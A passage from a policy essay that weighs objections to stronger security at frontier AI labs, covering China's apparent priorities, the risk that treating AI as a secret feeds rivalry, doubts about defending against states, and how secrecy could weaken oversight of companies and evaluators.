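China may also be less interested in stealing a frontier model than hawks assume. Kyle Chan told the House China committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI for manufacturing, health care and government services, and aren't trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks). If he is right, a billion-dollar operation against an American lab is unlikely for now. Aschenbrenner also doubted in 2024 that the Chinese leadership had grasped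 the importance of such AI, and saw this as a chance to prepare. But China could change its intelligence priorities in weeks, while a developer would need years to build an SL5 training site.

Another objection is that treating AI as a military secret makes conflict more likely. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his account of national rivalry helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe. This is a serious objection to a secret government project, because China would probably try to match it. It applies less to stronger security at existing labs. A developer that expects China to steal its next model has a reason to hurry, but if it trusted its defences, it could slow down for safety tests.

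Others, including some of the experts RAND consulted, doubt that any defence can stop a determined state. The Apollo researcher replies that weaker security still reduces the number of groups that can steal a model, and that a government that stole one would have its own reasons to keep it from terrorists. This argument supports SL3 and SL4 even if SL5 is impossible.

Secrecy could also weaken oversight. Mahmood says AI companies have discouraged security staff from telling policymakers about serious weaknesses, and that restrictive agreements have kept researchers from criticising security practices. Making research a state secret, as Arnold proposes for high-risk models, could give companies and officials more power to silence both groups. The government could limit this risk by requiring developers to publish test results, incidents and security budgets while keeping weights and technical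 methods secret. It could also protect employees who report weaknesses to Congress and vet independent evaluators to work inside the secure sites. Those evaluators would still have to leave some evidence behind, so the public would have to take more of their conclusions on trust.
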